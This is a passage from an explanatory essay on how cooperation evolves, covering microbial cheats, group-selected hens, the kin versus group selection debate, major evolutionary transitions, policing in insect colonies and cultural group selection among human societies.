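Restricted movement doesn't always favour restraint, though. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) point out that it favours low transmission to new hosts, and a virus can have low transmission because it exploits its present host rapaciously. They used strains of this kind, which killed shared cells faster and spread to new hosts less well. Kerr's prudent viruses were the more productive ones when alone, and population structure can favour restraint only if restraint and productivity are linked in this way.

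### Winning until nobody is left

In the two-group example, a group of only cheats still replaces itself, with 1 offspring each, but real cheats may do worse. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by gathering into mounds called fruiting bodies, where some of the cells turn into hardy spores. In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed cooperators with cheats that make spores poorly by themselves but do well among cooperators, and put the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. In some populations, natural selection kept favoring the cheats until too few cells could form spores and the whole population died out.

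New experiments on the same species suggest that small founding groups protect some cooperative traits but not others. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, followed four such traits as populations of *Myxococcus* evolved through repeated bottlenecks, events that leave few survivors to found the next population. Severe bottlenecks favoured growth and the formation of fruiting bodies, but not predation or germination. Having few founders makes a group more uniform, but that apparently isn't enough to favour every cooperative trait.

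How often cells run into each other may matter too. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) reports that density limited the coexistence of cooperators and cheats in a yeast experiment. Researchers controlled the population's density, and so how often cells came into physical contact.

### Hens selected by the cage

Farmers usually breed from the best individuals. This can go wrong with laying hens that share a cage, because a hen may do well at the expense of the others. From 1982, the geneticist William Muir tried choosing whole cages instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed each cock's daughters together and kept or rejected each family as a group.

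| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths in a year** | 68% | 8.8% |
| **Average days survived in a year** | 169 | 348 |
| **Eggs per living hen per day** | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| **Eggs per hen housed** | 91 | 237 |

Most of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer. Their average survival doubled, while a living hen's rate of laying rose by about a third. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, faster than Muir expected. By the sixth, the selected hens died no more often in shared cages than unselected hens did in individual cages (9.1%). Because the unselected hens lived alone, the comparison doesn't rule out that better conditions over the years also helped. But sharing a cage was no longer much of a danger, and Muir suggests that farmers might not need to trim the birds' beaks anymore.

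This method doesn't require family groups. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* (2014), a review of livestock breeding, describes Michael Wade's experiments on flour beetles in groups he assembled at random. Selecting whole groups raised or lowered their population size, while selecting individuals had no effect. Charles Goodnight got a similar result for leaf area in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant. These experiments show that groups can differ in ways that selection can act on. However, a breeder who discards entire groups selects much more strictly than most natural environments do.

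### One process or two?

Supporters of group selection and of kin selection (the process that Hamilton's rule describes) can both cite Muir's hens as evidence, because he selected groups and the groups were families. Biologists have argued for decades over whether the two are different causes of cooperation or different ways of describing the same cause.

Group selection is controversial partly because of a theory V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed in the 1960s, that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group and that groups without such restraint die out. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (2013) lists the conditions under which this kind of selection works best. Groups should be small, their members should be closely related and seldom move between groups, and a group that fails should leave no survivors to breed elsewhere.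 Most biologists think that combination is too rare to explain much cooperation in nature.

In 2007, David Sloan Wilson and E. O. Wilson argued that their colleagues had been too quick to reject group selection entirely. Selfish individuals beat altruists within groups, but altruistic groups beat selfish groups, and in their view the task was to find out which effect is stronger in each case. In the same year, West, Griffin and Andy Gardner argued that the newer models of group selection are mathematically equivalent to kin selection but harder to apply, and that loose talk of group selection had caused much needless confusion.

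For the two groups of 100, one line of algebra turned the condition from the Price equation into Hamilton's rule, so the two are equivalent. One biologist can say that cooperators spread because group A outgrew group B, and another that they spread because the benefits went mostly to carriers of the same gene. Both explanations account for the same 600 offspring and the same 57%. Which is more useful probably depends on the organism. A cage of hens has an obvious boundary, but in many wild populations somebody has to define the groups before measuring their growth, and relatedness can be easier to measure.

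The dispute became much fiercer in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness in *Nature*. The inclusive fitness effect of an act is the sum of its effects on everyone's reproduction, each multiplied by the actor's relatedness to the individual affected. The three argued that the idea had little value for explaining social behaviour, including eusociality, in which workers give up breeding to help others breed, as in ants, termites and some bees and wasps. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, recalls that Wilson was once one of the theory's main supporters, and that 137 biologists signed one of the replies criticising the 2010 paper.

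Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, re-examined the 2010 model and argued that relatedness matters to how eusociality evolves. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, accused them of distorting the original paper and of modelling things that don't happen in nature. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (2015), Queller and his colleagues interpreted Nowak and Allen's defence as the claim that, if relatedness is high and doesn't vary, other factors must decide which species become eusocial. They replied that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule, because if *r* is the same everywhere, only *b* and *c* can differ. They seem to be right on that point, and it largely undermines the claim that the 2010 model had overturned kin selection.

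Biologists still disagree about inclusive fitness. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (November 2026) respond to recent proposals to replace it in textbooks with another way of counting an organism's success. They conclude that the replacement doesn't predict the direction of natural selection on its own, and that where it seemed to, two errors had cancelled out.

A more serious difficulty arises when the effects of cooperation don't simply add up. Suppose organisms meet in pairs with a relatedness of 0.25. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, and two cooperators who meet each gain 1 extra because their efforts reinforce each other. If *p* is the cooperators' share of the population, a cooperator's partner also cooperates with probability 0.25 + 0.75*p*, so cooperators gain if

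−1 + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 + 0.75*p*) > 0, which simplifies to *p* > 1/3.

Under Hamilton's rule, cooperation should always lose when *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and relatedness is 0.25, because 0.25 × 2 is less than 1. Defenders of the rule can make it hold exactly by estimating *b* and *c* statistically from the whole population, so that they include the effect of reinforcement. But *b* and *c* then change as cooperators become more common, so anyone using the rule has to re-estimate them each generation.

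Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, instead derives a family of Price equations and a matching family of rules, so that a biologist can choose one that fits how the organisms affect one another. Hamilton's original rule is one of the simpler members. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), a commentary on his work, welcomes the greater realism but notes that his method, like the statistical repair, does not predict the outcome of selection. For the pairs above, the prediction has to come from the payoffs, which imply that cooperators die out if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above it.

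## How did genes, cells and insects come to cooperate in larger units?

A bacterium that releases an iron-collecting molecule for its neighbours still reproduces on its own. A liver cell's distant, single-celled ancestors did too, but the liver cell has lost that independence. Its descendants die when the body dies, and only eggs or sperm pass on copies of its genes.

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that changes like this have happened several times. In a major transition, units that once reproduced alone come to reproduce only as part of a larger unit. Their list, summarised in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, begins with separate genes joining into chromosomes and ends with primate groups becoming human societies.

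In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) apply a stricter test that many well-known cooperators fail. The parts must be unable to reproduce outside the whole, and they must conflict so little that the whole behaves like one organism.

| | Have the parts lost the ability to reproduce alone? | Is conflict inside negligible? |
|---|---|---|
| **Animals, plants** | Yes | Yes |
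| **Honeybee and leafcutter ant colonies** | Yes | Yes |
| **Colonies of *Melipona*, a stingless bee** | Yes | No |
| **Social aphids** | No | Yes |
| **Slime moulds that gather when they starve** | No | No |
| **Legumes and the bacteria in their roots** | No | No |
| **Human societies** | No | No |

### Genes and mitochondria

The earliest genes probably floated loose inside simple cells. A gene that copied itself faster than the others would have taken up a growing share of its cell, even if that slowed the cell's growth. Joining the genes in a chromosome removes that advantage, because the cell copies the whole chain once each time it divides. Nobody can observe the original event, so this account is based on how living cells work.

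Some genes still cheat. Animals carry chromosomes in pairs, and each member of a pair normally has an even chance of getting into a given egg or sperm. The *t* haplotype, a block of genes in house mice, disables sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy passes it to about 90% of his offspring. Females pass it to the usual 50%, so the average is 70%, or 1.4 times the fair rate. While the block is rare, it could therefore spread even if its carriers had a quarter fewer young. Males with two copies are sterile, which keeps it from taking over. Genes elsewhere in the genome are also passed on less when carriers have fewer young, so mutations that suppress such blocks tend to spread.

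Biologists call genes like these selfish genetic elements. Another kind inserts copies of itself at new places in the genome, and the remains of such elements make up nearly half of human DNA.

The complex cell formed from two organisms, unlike chromosomes, which joined genes inside one cell. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal, plant and fungal cells, descend from free-living bacteria that another single-celled organism took in. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses David Queller's terms, calling transitions between unrelated partners, like this one, egalitarian and those between relatives fraternal.

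A mitochondrion that copied itself faster than the others would leave more descendants inside its cell, even if it produced less energy. Some mutant mitochondria in baker's yeast do this, and the cells that carry them grow slowly. In most animals, inheritance removes most of this advantage because offspring get their mitochondria only from their mother. The mitochondria in one animal are therefore close relatives, and a female's mitochondria reach the next generation only if she breeds.

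Under that arrangement, males do not help mitochondrial genes spread. In some plants that would normally make both pollen and seeds, mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making pollen. If this leaves more resources for seeds, those genes spread at the expense of the nuclear genes that the pollen would have carried. West and colleagues cite this as a conflict that persists inside an otherwise unified organism.

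Partners that meet anew each generation need some other safeguard. Legumes take in nitrogen-supplying bacteria from the soil and give fewer resources to root nodules whose bacteria supply little nitrogen. A small squid takes in glowing bacteria from the sea as camouflage and expels those that don't glow. Sanctions like these can sustain cooperation between unrelated partners. But legumes and squid can grow and reproduce without their bacteria, and neither partnership has become a single organism.

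### Bodies that start from one cell

A cell in an animal's body could leave more descendants for a while by dividing whenever it had enough food. Most of the long-term gain from cheating this way disappears because the next body starts from a single cell. Having few founders helps cooperators, and with only one founder, every group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of cheats, apart from new mutations. A mutation that makes liver cells cheat dies with the body. If such a mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the next body has it, leaving no cooperators to exploit.

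Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* live separately until food runs out, then crawl together and build a stalk topped with spores. About a fifth of them die forming the stalk. The cells may come from different strains, and a strain gains at the others' expense if it puts more of its cells into the spores and fewer into the stalk.

*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared these two ways of forming a group across 168 species. In 149 of them, daughter cells stay with their parent, which makes the group clonal (genetically identical, barring mutation). In the other 19, separate cells come together. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had become obligately multicellular, meaning that they could no longer complete their life cycle as single cells, but none of the five lineages whose cells come together had. Clonal species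 also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells.

Five lineages is a small sample, but if the way groups form made no difference, all nine successes would fall among the 12 clonal lineages only about 0.9% of the time, treating the lineages as independent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but habitat could account for part of the pattern. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* (Fisher, Shik and Boomsma, 2020) tested John Bonner's older proposal that clonal groups evolve more often in water and gathering groups more often on land.

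Experiments with yeast avoid some of these problems. When baker's yeast loses the gene *ACE2*, daughter cells stay attached and grow into branching clusters, which researchers call snowflakes. New clusters form when branches break off, so each one is clonal. In 2018, Ozan Bozdag started a long experiment in which researchers keep the clusters that sink fastest each day. By his account, it has passed 7,500 generations. Over the first 3,000 generations, the clusters became about 20,000 times as large, big enough to see without a microscope, and went from weaker than gelatine to as tough as wood.

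Tong, Datta and Ratcliff (2025) followed the yeast through 1,000 rounds and found that its cells had doubled their whole set of chromosomes early on and kept the extra copies. The doubling made the cells larger, which made the clusters larger. Ratcliff called the discovery "completely serendipitous" in Georgia Tech's *Scientists uncover key mechanism in evolution*.

*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compared snowflake yeast with yeast whose cells clump with whatever cells are nearby. Both adapted to the same daily routine of growing and sinking. The snowflake yeast improved mostly because its groups survived better, while the clumping yeast improved mostly because its cells divided faster. Selection had begun to shape whole groups of snowflake yeast but was still acting mainly on individual cells in the clumping yeast.

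*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* (Driscoll and Travisano, 2017) reports that another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, evolved clonal clusters, which then stuck to one another. The combined clusters did better than solitary ones when selection favored size, but combining also allowed cheats to join them. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes one such cheat, a single-celled strain that attaches to clusters, sinks with them and grows faster than they do.

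In all these experiments, the researchers chose to reward size, much as Muir selected whole cages of hens. The snowflakes still consist of one type of cell, without the division of labour found in an animal.

### Cancer

Starting from one cell doesn't stop cheating cells from arising later. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and mutations build up as they divide. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) describe cancer as a breakdown of cooperation in five areas. Cancer cells divide when they shouldn't, survive when they should die, neglect their specialised work, take more than their share of resources and damage their surroundings. They looked for cancer-like growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae, and found disordered cell specialisation in every form of multicellular life.

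Bodies nevertheless control most of this cheating. In more than 9,000 post-mortems, cancer was found in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds. Large animals have more cells that could become cancerous, but whales and elephants get less cancer than their size would suggest. Elephants have about 20 copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have one, so larger animals may have evolved stronger controls on cheating cells.

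A tumour normally dies with its host, but a few have survived by spreading to new hosts. One that spreads between dogs when they mate began in a single dog thousands of years ago. Another spreads among Tasmanian devils when they bite each other, and has killed most of the devils in many areas since the 1990s. Aktipis and colleagues report that a blood cancer in softshell clams reaches 95% of some populations in autumn. In 2015, Michael Metzger and colleagues showed that the cancer cells in clams along the Atlantic coast of North America belonged to one lineage, which had spread from clam to clam.

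### Families of insects

An insect colony can start from a single mated pair, though it has too many members to start from one cell. A worker that lays her own eggs gains offspring while her nestmates do her share of the work. By Hamilton's rule, whether she benefits overall depends on how closely she is related to the siblings she could raise instead.

In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes. Sisters with the same father therefore share all of his genes, and each extra father lowers the average relatedness between sisters.

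| | Queen mated with 1 male | 2 males | 10 males |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relatedness between sisters** | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Average relatedness to a sibling (half of them brothers, at 0.25)** | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| **Siblings a worker must raise to make up for one offspring of her own** | 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| **Relatedness to another worker's son** | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker's relatedness to her own offspring is 0.5. If her mother mated only once, her average relatedness to her siblings is also 0.5, so selection favours helping even if she is only slightly better at raising siblings than offspring. West and colleagues argue that if the mother mated with several males, a larger benefit may still favour helping, but it can't remove the conflict over whose young to raise. They conclude that a major transition requires more than satisfying Hamilton's rule.

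In *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008) tested whether single mating was important to the evolution of eusociality. They collected data on how often females mate in 267 species of eusocial ants, bees and wasps, and used the species' family tree to infer how their ancestors mated. The species belong to eight lineages in which eusociality evolved separately, and single mating was the ancestral state in all eight. Mating with many males, as honeybee queens do, evolved later.

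*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that the strength of this evidence depends on how common single mating was to begin with. If 90% of ancestral species mated once, all eight lineages would start that way by chance 43% of the time, compared with 0.4% if half did. E. O. Wilson similarly complained in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* that the study left out many lineages that never became eusocial.

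In the same study, no species with high levels of multiple mating had workers that could still mate and start their own colonies. This result is harder to explain away than the first. In the lineages with such species, workers had lost the ability to start colonies this way before multiple mating evolved, or at the same time. So multiple mating apparently reduced kinship within colonies only once workers could no longer go back to breeding on their own.

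Theorists still disagree about how essential single mating is. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, reworked a mathematical analysis that had found monogamy had no consistent effect on worker sterility, and concluded that monogamy does promote it. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* finds that eusociality could originate when females have two or even three mates if colonies are productive enough, but that only single mating would work at the productivity measured in one paper wasp. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, objects to another model, in which mothers create helpers by underfeeding their young, because he thinks it describes situations that never occurred in nature. He adds that multiple mating is rare in several of the relevant groups of bees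 and wasps. If it was equally rare among their ancestors, the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence that single mating was essential.

### Police in the hive

Kinship doesn't make every worker work, even in a colony with a single father. A worker that has never mated can still lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), calculate how many workers should lay eggs if nothing stops them.

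Let *r* be the relatedness between sisters, and suppose *e* workers lay eggs and *w* don't. In a large colony without policing, nearly all the males are workers' sons. On the scale that applies in that case, a worker's relatedness is 1 to her own son and *r* to the other males and to the young queens. By switching to laying, she replaces some of those males with her own sons, a gain of (1 − *r*)/*e*. The colony loses her work, which costs her 2*r*/*w* because it then raises fewer males and queens. Laying stops spreading when

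(1 − *r*)/*e* = 2*r*/*w*, which gives a laying share of *e*/(*e* + *w*) = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

That is 14% of workers if the queen mated once, 33% if she mated twice and 54% if she mated with ten males, which is roughly the number for a honeybee queen. About 40% of workers do lay eggs in honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, compared with no more than 0.1% in colonies that have one.

Differences in how often insect workers lay their own eggs come mostly from policing. Honeybee workers find and destroy eggs that other workers have laid, so a worker who lays loses working time and usually gets no son. In 2006, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared honeybees with nine species of wasp. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates destroyed more of the workers' eggs. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid in species whose workers were more closely related, the opposite of what kinship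 alone would predict. In colonies without a queen, where there was no policing, the pattern reversed, and fewer workers laid in species whose workers were more closely related. A comparison of ten species can establish only a correlation, but the queenless colonies come close to an experiment in removing policing.

Relatedness also helps explain why workers police each other by destroying each other's eggs. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons but only 0.15 to another worker's sons, so she helps her own genes by destroying a worker's egg to make room for a queen's egg. Across 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of males. Where workers were more closely related to other workers' sons, the average was 14%. But workers also police in some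 species with single-mated queens, such as the European hornet, where relatedness alone would not favor it. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists have neglected a simpler reason for policing, which is that egg-laying workers make the colony less efficient.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers find little evidence that coercion created the first insect societies. Many coercive behaviours make sense only in a society that already exists. Policing probably came later, and made cooperation much stricter in colonies that began as close families.

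Too many *Melipona* bee larvae become queens because the workers can't prevent it. Honeybee workers decide which larvae become queens by feeding a few of them royal jelly in special large cells, and only about 0.01% of females become queens. *Melipona* larvae grow up in identical sealed cells, each with enough food to make a queen. Up to 20% become queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year. The workers kill the surplus queens, and the colony loses the work those bees would have done. Wenseleers and Ratnieks called this a tragedy of the commons in the title of a 2004 paper.

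Some insects also evade policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, whose policing keeps them from breeding. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. In southern Africa, some workers of the Cape honeybee enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and lay eggs that the hosts don't destroy, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Cape workers can produce daughters without mating, so the invaders multiply until the host colony collapses. Several hundred ant species live as parasites on other ants' colonies, and some of these no longer produce workers of their own.

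### How rare is success?

Ratcliff (2026), in *Evolutionary Transitions to Multicellularity*, counts at least 45 origins of multicellular life among organisms with complex cells, with more in bacteria and archaea. Most led only to simple groups. Fisher, Cornwallis and West count five lineages with complex bodies, and Aktipis and colleagues count at least seven. As far as anyone knows, all complex cells descend from a single origin.

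Hughes and colleagues list about 34 origins of eusociality across all animals. Half are in aphids, but these have produced only about 50 species in total, whereas ants and termites, with one origin each, account for more than four fifths of the species listed.

The first step, forming groups, can be quick. Ratcliff reports that yeast, algae, bacteria and relatives of animals have done this in the laboratory within 100 to 750 generations. The later steps seem to take far longer, and nobody has observed a complete transition. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, and the complex cell appeared perhaps 2 billion years ago. Animals are probably less than a billion years old, and ants and termites less than 200 million.

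Biologists cannot calculate how often cooperation in larger units has succeeded, because groups that broke up early left almost no trace. It has not replaced single-celled life, since the great majority of organisms alive today are single cells. By weight, however, most life is multicellular. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that plants contain about 80% of the carbon in living things, and bacteria about 13%.

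The parts of the successful units lost their independence in the process. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes of their own and can't live outside a cell. Honeybee workers can't mate, and the queens of the more specialised termites can't raise young without workers. West and colleagues note that almost no research explains why parts lose abilities like these, though they probably lose them through extreme specialisation.

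The ability to reproduce independently is hard to regain once lost. Some single-celled parasites no longer have mitochondria, but those mitochondria disappeared rather than going back to living alone. The dog tumour and the invading Cape bees did regain a way to reproduce outside the body or colony they came from, and both live as parasites. People never lost that ability, since they can leave one group and raise children in another.

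## Have cooperative human groups outcompeted less cooperative ones?

People can leave one group and raise children in another, so neighbouring tribes tend to be genetically similar, and cooperators gain little when groups are alike. Customs can stay different for much longer, because newcomers often adopt the customs of the people they join. From the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built the theory of cultural group selection on this contrast. In this theory, groups follow different norms (shared rules for how to behave), and the norms that help a group succeed spread.

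A group's customs can spread when it drives out, absorbs or outnumbers its neighbours, when the neighbours copy it, or when people leave badly run groups to join it. A defeated clan's customs may disappear even if every member survives and settles elsewhere.

### How different do the groups have to be?

According to Richerson and colleagues (2016), cultural group selection requires that people learn norms from one another and pass them on, that norms differ between groups, and that those differences often determine which groups succeed.

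Researchers use *F*ST, the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups, to measure how much groups differ. It replaces relatedness in Hamilton's rule, so a norm that disadvantages the person who follows it spreads if its benefit to the group is more than 1/*F*ST times that person's loss.

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) asked 759 herders in northern Kenya whether they agreed with 49 norms on matters such as raiding, punishment and family life. The herders came from nine clans in four ethnic groups.

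| | *F*ST | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Norms, between ethnic groups** | 0.087 to 0.215 | 5 to 11 |
| **Norms, between clans or territories within an ethnic group** | 0.002 to 0.058 | 17 to 500 |
| **Genes, between neighbouring ethnic groups in Congo** | 0.002 at most | 500 or more |

A norm that harms a warrior by 1 unit and benefits his people by 20 could therefore spread through competition between ethnic groups, while a gene with the same effects could not. But these figures are averages over all 49 norms, and a norm that harms its followers may vary less between groups because people everywhere have a reason to drop it.

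### Why would anyone keep to a costly norm?

Early versions of the theory relied on conformity. If people copy whatever most of their neighbours do, a group of cooperators can stay cooperative even though a free-rider would do better. Smith (2020) reviews the evidence in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* and finds little sign of this. In economic games, people tend to copy whoever earns the most, which often reduces cooperation because the highest earners are the most selfish. *Why humans might help strangers* cites mathematical models in which conformity hinders the evolution of helping.

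Later versions rely on punishment. If everyone punishes people who break a norm and people who fail to punish them, obeying is in each person's interest. This can keep almost any norm in place, including a harmful one. Different groups therefore settle on different norms, and competition between groups favours the useful ones. Smith doubts this version too. In experiments, people punish selectively, when it is likely to make others cooperate with them later, not simply because someone has broken a norm. People also don't always follow the norms they profess. Mukogodo parents in Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters.

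Smith thinks people often improve their rules because they see that the old ones work badly, which can happen without a rival group. That would explain why cooperation among foragers can change within a generation.

In 2012, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that groups don't copy themselves as genes do, and that people often invent customs on purpose, whereas mutations are random. He also argued that if competition between groups had made people self-sacrificing, rulers would not have to conscript, pay or threaten soldiers.

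Supporters reply that selection needs only lasting differences that affect success, whatever their origin, and that many customs do last. In 1995, C. R. Guglielmino and colleagues compared 47 traits across 277 African societies and found that family and kinship customs closely followed language groups, as they would if people had inherited both from the same ancestors. Boyd responds to the objection about self-sacrifice by saying that the theory now predicts norms that benefit the group and that people obey out of self-interest. This is a good answer, but it concedes much of Pinker's point, because Boyd and Richerson had earlier used the theory to explain why people act against their own interests.

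The hardest condition to establish is that norms decide which groups succeed. In *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account*, Barclay and Krupp (2016) accept that cultural group selection is plausible but say its supporters have not shown that it caused any particular trait. They would have to show that people acquired the trait through culture and that the trait directly made some groups more successful than others. In *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca*, Gomila reports that fieldwork in two multiethnic regions also failed to confirm two of the theory's central predictions.

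### Victory by force

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used anthropologists' records of clan warfare in New Guinea to make the first serious estimate of how fast the process could work. Turchin summarises their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans disappeared in each generation of 25 years. Across the peoples they studied, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. A clan typically disappeared when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans.

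The three concluded that a custom that helped its group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups. A simplified calculation gives similar figures. Suppose that 16.7% of the groups without the custom disappear each generation, that groups with it never do, and that the surviving groups of each kind fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a fifth each generation. The ratio must grow 81-fold for the custom to spread from one group in ten to nine in ten, which takes 24 generations, or about 600 years. If the custom only halves the risk of disappearing, from 20% to 10% per generation, the same spread takes about 930 years.

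That is fast enough to matter over the roughly 10,000 years since farming began, but far too slow to explain a change within a few generations. The New Guinea records show how often clans disappeared, but they don't establish that the losers were less cooperative than the winners.

New Guinea is also a problem for the idea that war builds large societies. It had intense warfare and some of the world's oldest farming, but no large states. Turchin attributes this to mountains and forest, which kept the wars small. Clans destroyed other clans of the same people, but whole peoples seldom destroyed one another, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages. War there could favour loyalty to the clan, but it did little to favour cooperation on any larger scale.

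He thinks war had the opposite effect on open plains. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) tested this in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* with a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia, divided into squares 100 kilometres across. Each farmed square starts as an independent society. Societies can gain "ultrasocial" traits, which are costly institutions, such as a professional bureaucracy, that help large numbers of strangers cooperate. They lose these traits much more easily than they gain them. Larger societies and those with more of these traits tend to win wars, and a conquered square may take on the victor's traits. Military techniques such as chariots and cavalry, which spread outwards from the Eurasian steppe, make this more likely.

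The researchers compared the simulation's results with maps of real states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in how often each farmed square had belonged to such a state, but only 16% when they left out the spread of military technology.

This is strong evidence that something about the steppe mattered, and horse warfare is the obvious candidate. The evidence about cooperation is weaker, because the maps record how large states were and the ultrasocial traits exist only in the simulation. Cavalry might also have helped rulers hold more territory through fear. Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) have since directly compared the populations and institutions of hundreds of societies. Their results fit a model in which a society with a million times as many people has about ten times as much institutional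 complexity. Large societies seem to need elaborate institutions, but these results don't show whether societies with better institutions defeated the others.

*Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States* (Bennett, 2016) offers a rival account of how large states spread. It simulates parts of the same region over the same 3,000 years and attributes the spread to repeated crises inside states. In a 2020 follow-up to the 2013 work, Thomas Currie, Turchin and others found that large states were more common near the steppe and also where people had farmed for longer. The farming result suggests that institutions take time to develop even when war favours them.

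Richerson, commenting on Turchin's blog post *Can Math Explain History*, gave much of the credit to peacemakers, because they invent the institutions that let former enemies live together. Turchin agreed. War may then decide which institutions survive without creating them. Societies also shrink and lose complexity, though *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases have been more common.

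### Victory by growth

A society can also displace its neighbours by feeding more people. *Spread of the cycles* cites an estimate that farming states had three times the population density of farming regions without a state. This advantage is hard to separate from force, because a larger harvest also supports a larger army.

Churches in the United States are a clearer case, since they don't conquer one another. In 2001, Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde found that differences in birth rates changed the relative sizes of Protestant denominations during the twentieth century more than conversions did. The Hutterites, who live in communes and share their property, have grown very quickly because they have large families and few of them leave. The norm most directly responsible for their growth is having many children, and a less cooperative group with the same norm might also grow.

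### Victory by being copied

British firms made the first synthetic dyes in the nineteenth century. German firms then persuaded their provincial governments to pay for research chemists at universities, hired those chemists' students, and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900, German firms dominated the world market. Johann Peter Murmann's 2003 history of the industry attributes some of their advantage to support that they had obtained together and could all use. Rivals could adopt the German system without being conquered, and British and American firms, universities and governments later copied it on a large scale.

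Copying another society's institutions is much faster than replacing the whole society, but it is hard to do. Outsiders rarely see how all the rules fit together, and one person can't try out a rule that works only if most people follow it. People can avoid this problem by moving to a group that already has the institutions. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, participants could choose between a group that allowed its members to punish free-riders and one that didn't. They readily moved to the group with punishment.

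Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele looked for the effect in ordinary workplaces in *The origins of human prosociality* (2018). They report that people are more trusting if they work in firms that face more competition, and that trust rises in US states where competition increases and among people who move to more competitive industries. The last result suggests that workers themselves become more trusting, so the survival of more trusting firms can't be the whole explanation. However, none of these comparisons shows that firms with trusting workers drove out the others.

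The three also ran a laboratory experiment in which players could contribute to a shared pool. In the competitive version, players received their share only if their group contributed at least as much as another, randomly chosen group. Competition raised contributions in every round, and the players afterwards expressed more trust in people generally.

Some of the extra giving may have been self-interest, because the contest changes how much a contributor gets back. In a made-up example, each member of a group receives 0.4 for every unit in the pool, the pool holds 20 units, and the rival group has 21. Ordinarily, someone who adds a unit gets back only 0.4 of it, but in the contest that unit raises their payout from nothing to 8.4. Self-interest doesn't so easily explain why the players also became more trusting.

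Competition had an even larger effect in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, an experiment in which the lowest-earning third of groups dropped out after ten rounds. Under that threat, people contributed 92% of their money on average, compared with 35% in the ordinary game. They gave almost everything from the start, before any group dropped out, so the experiment shows how quickly people unite against a threat rather than how cooperative groups gradually replace the rest.

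### Friends inside, enemies outside

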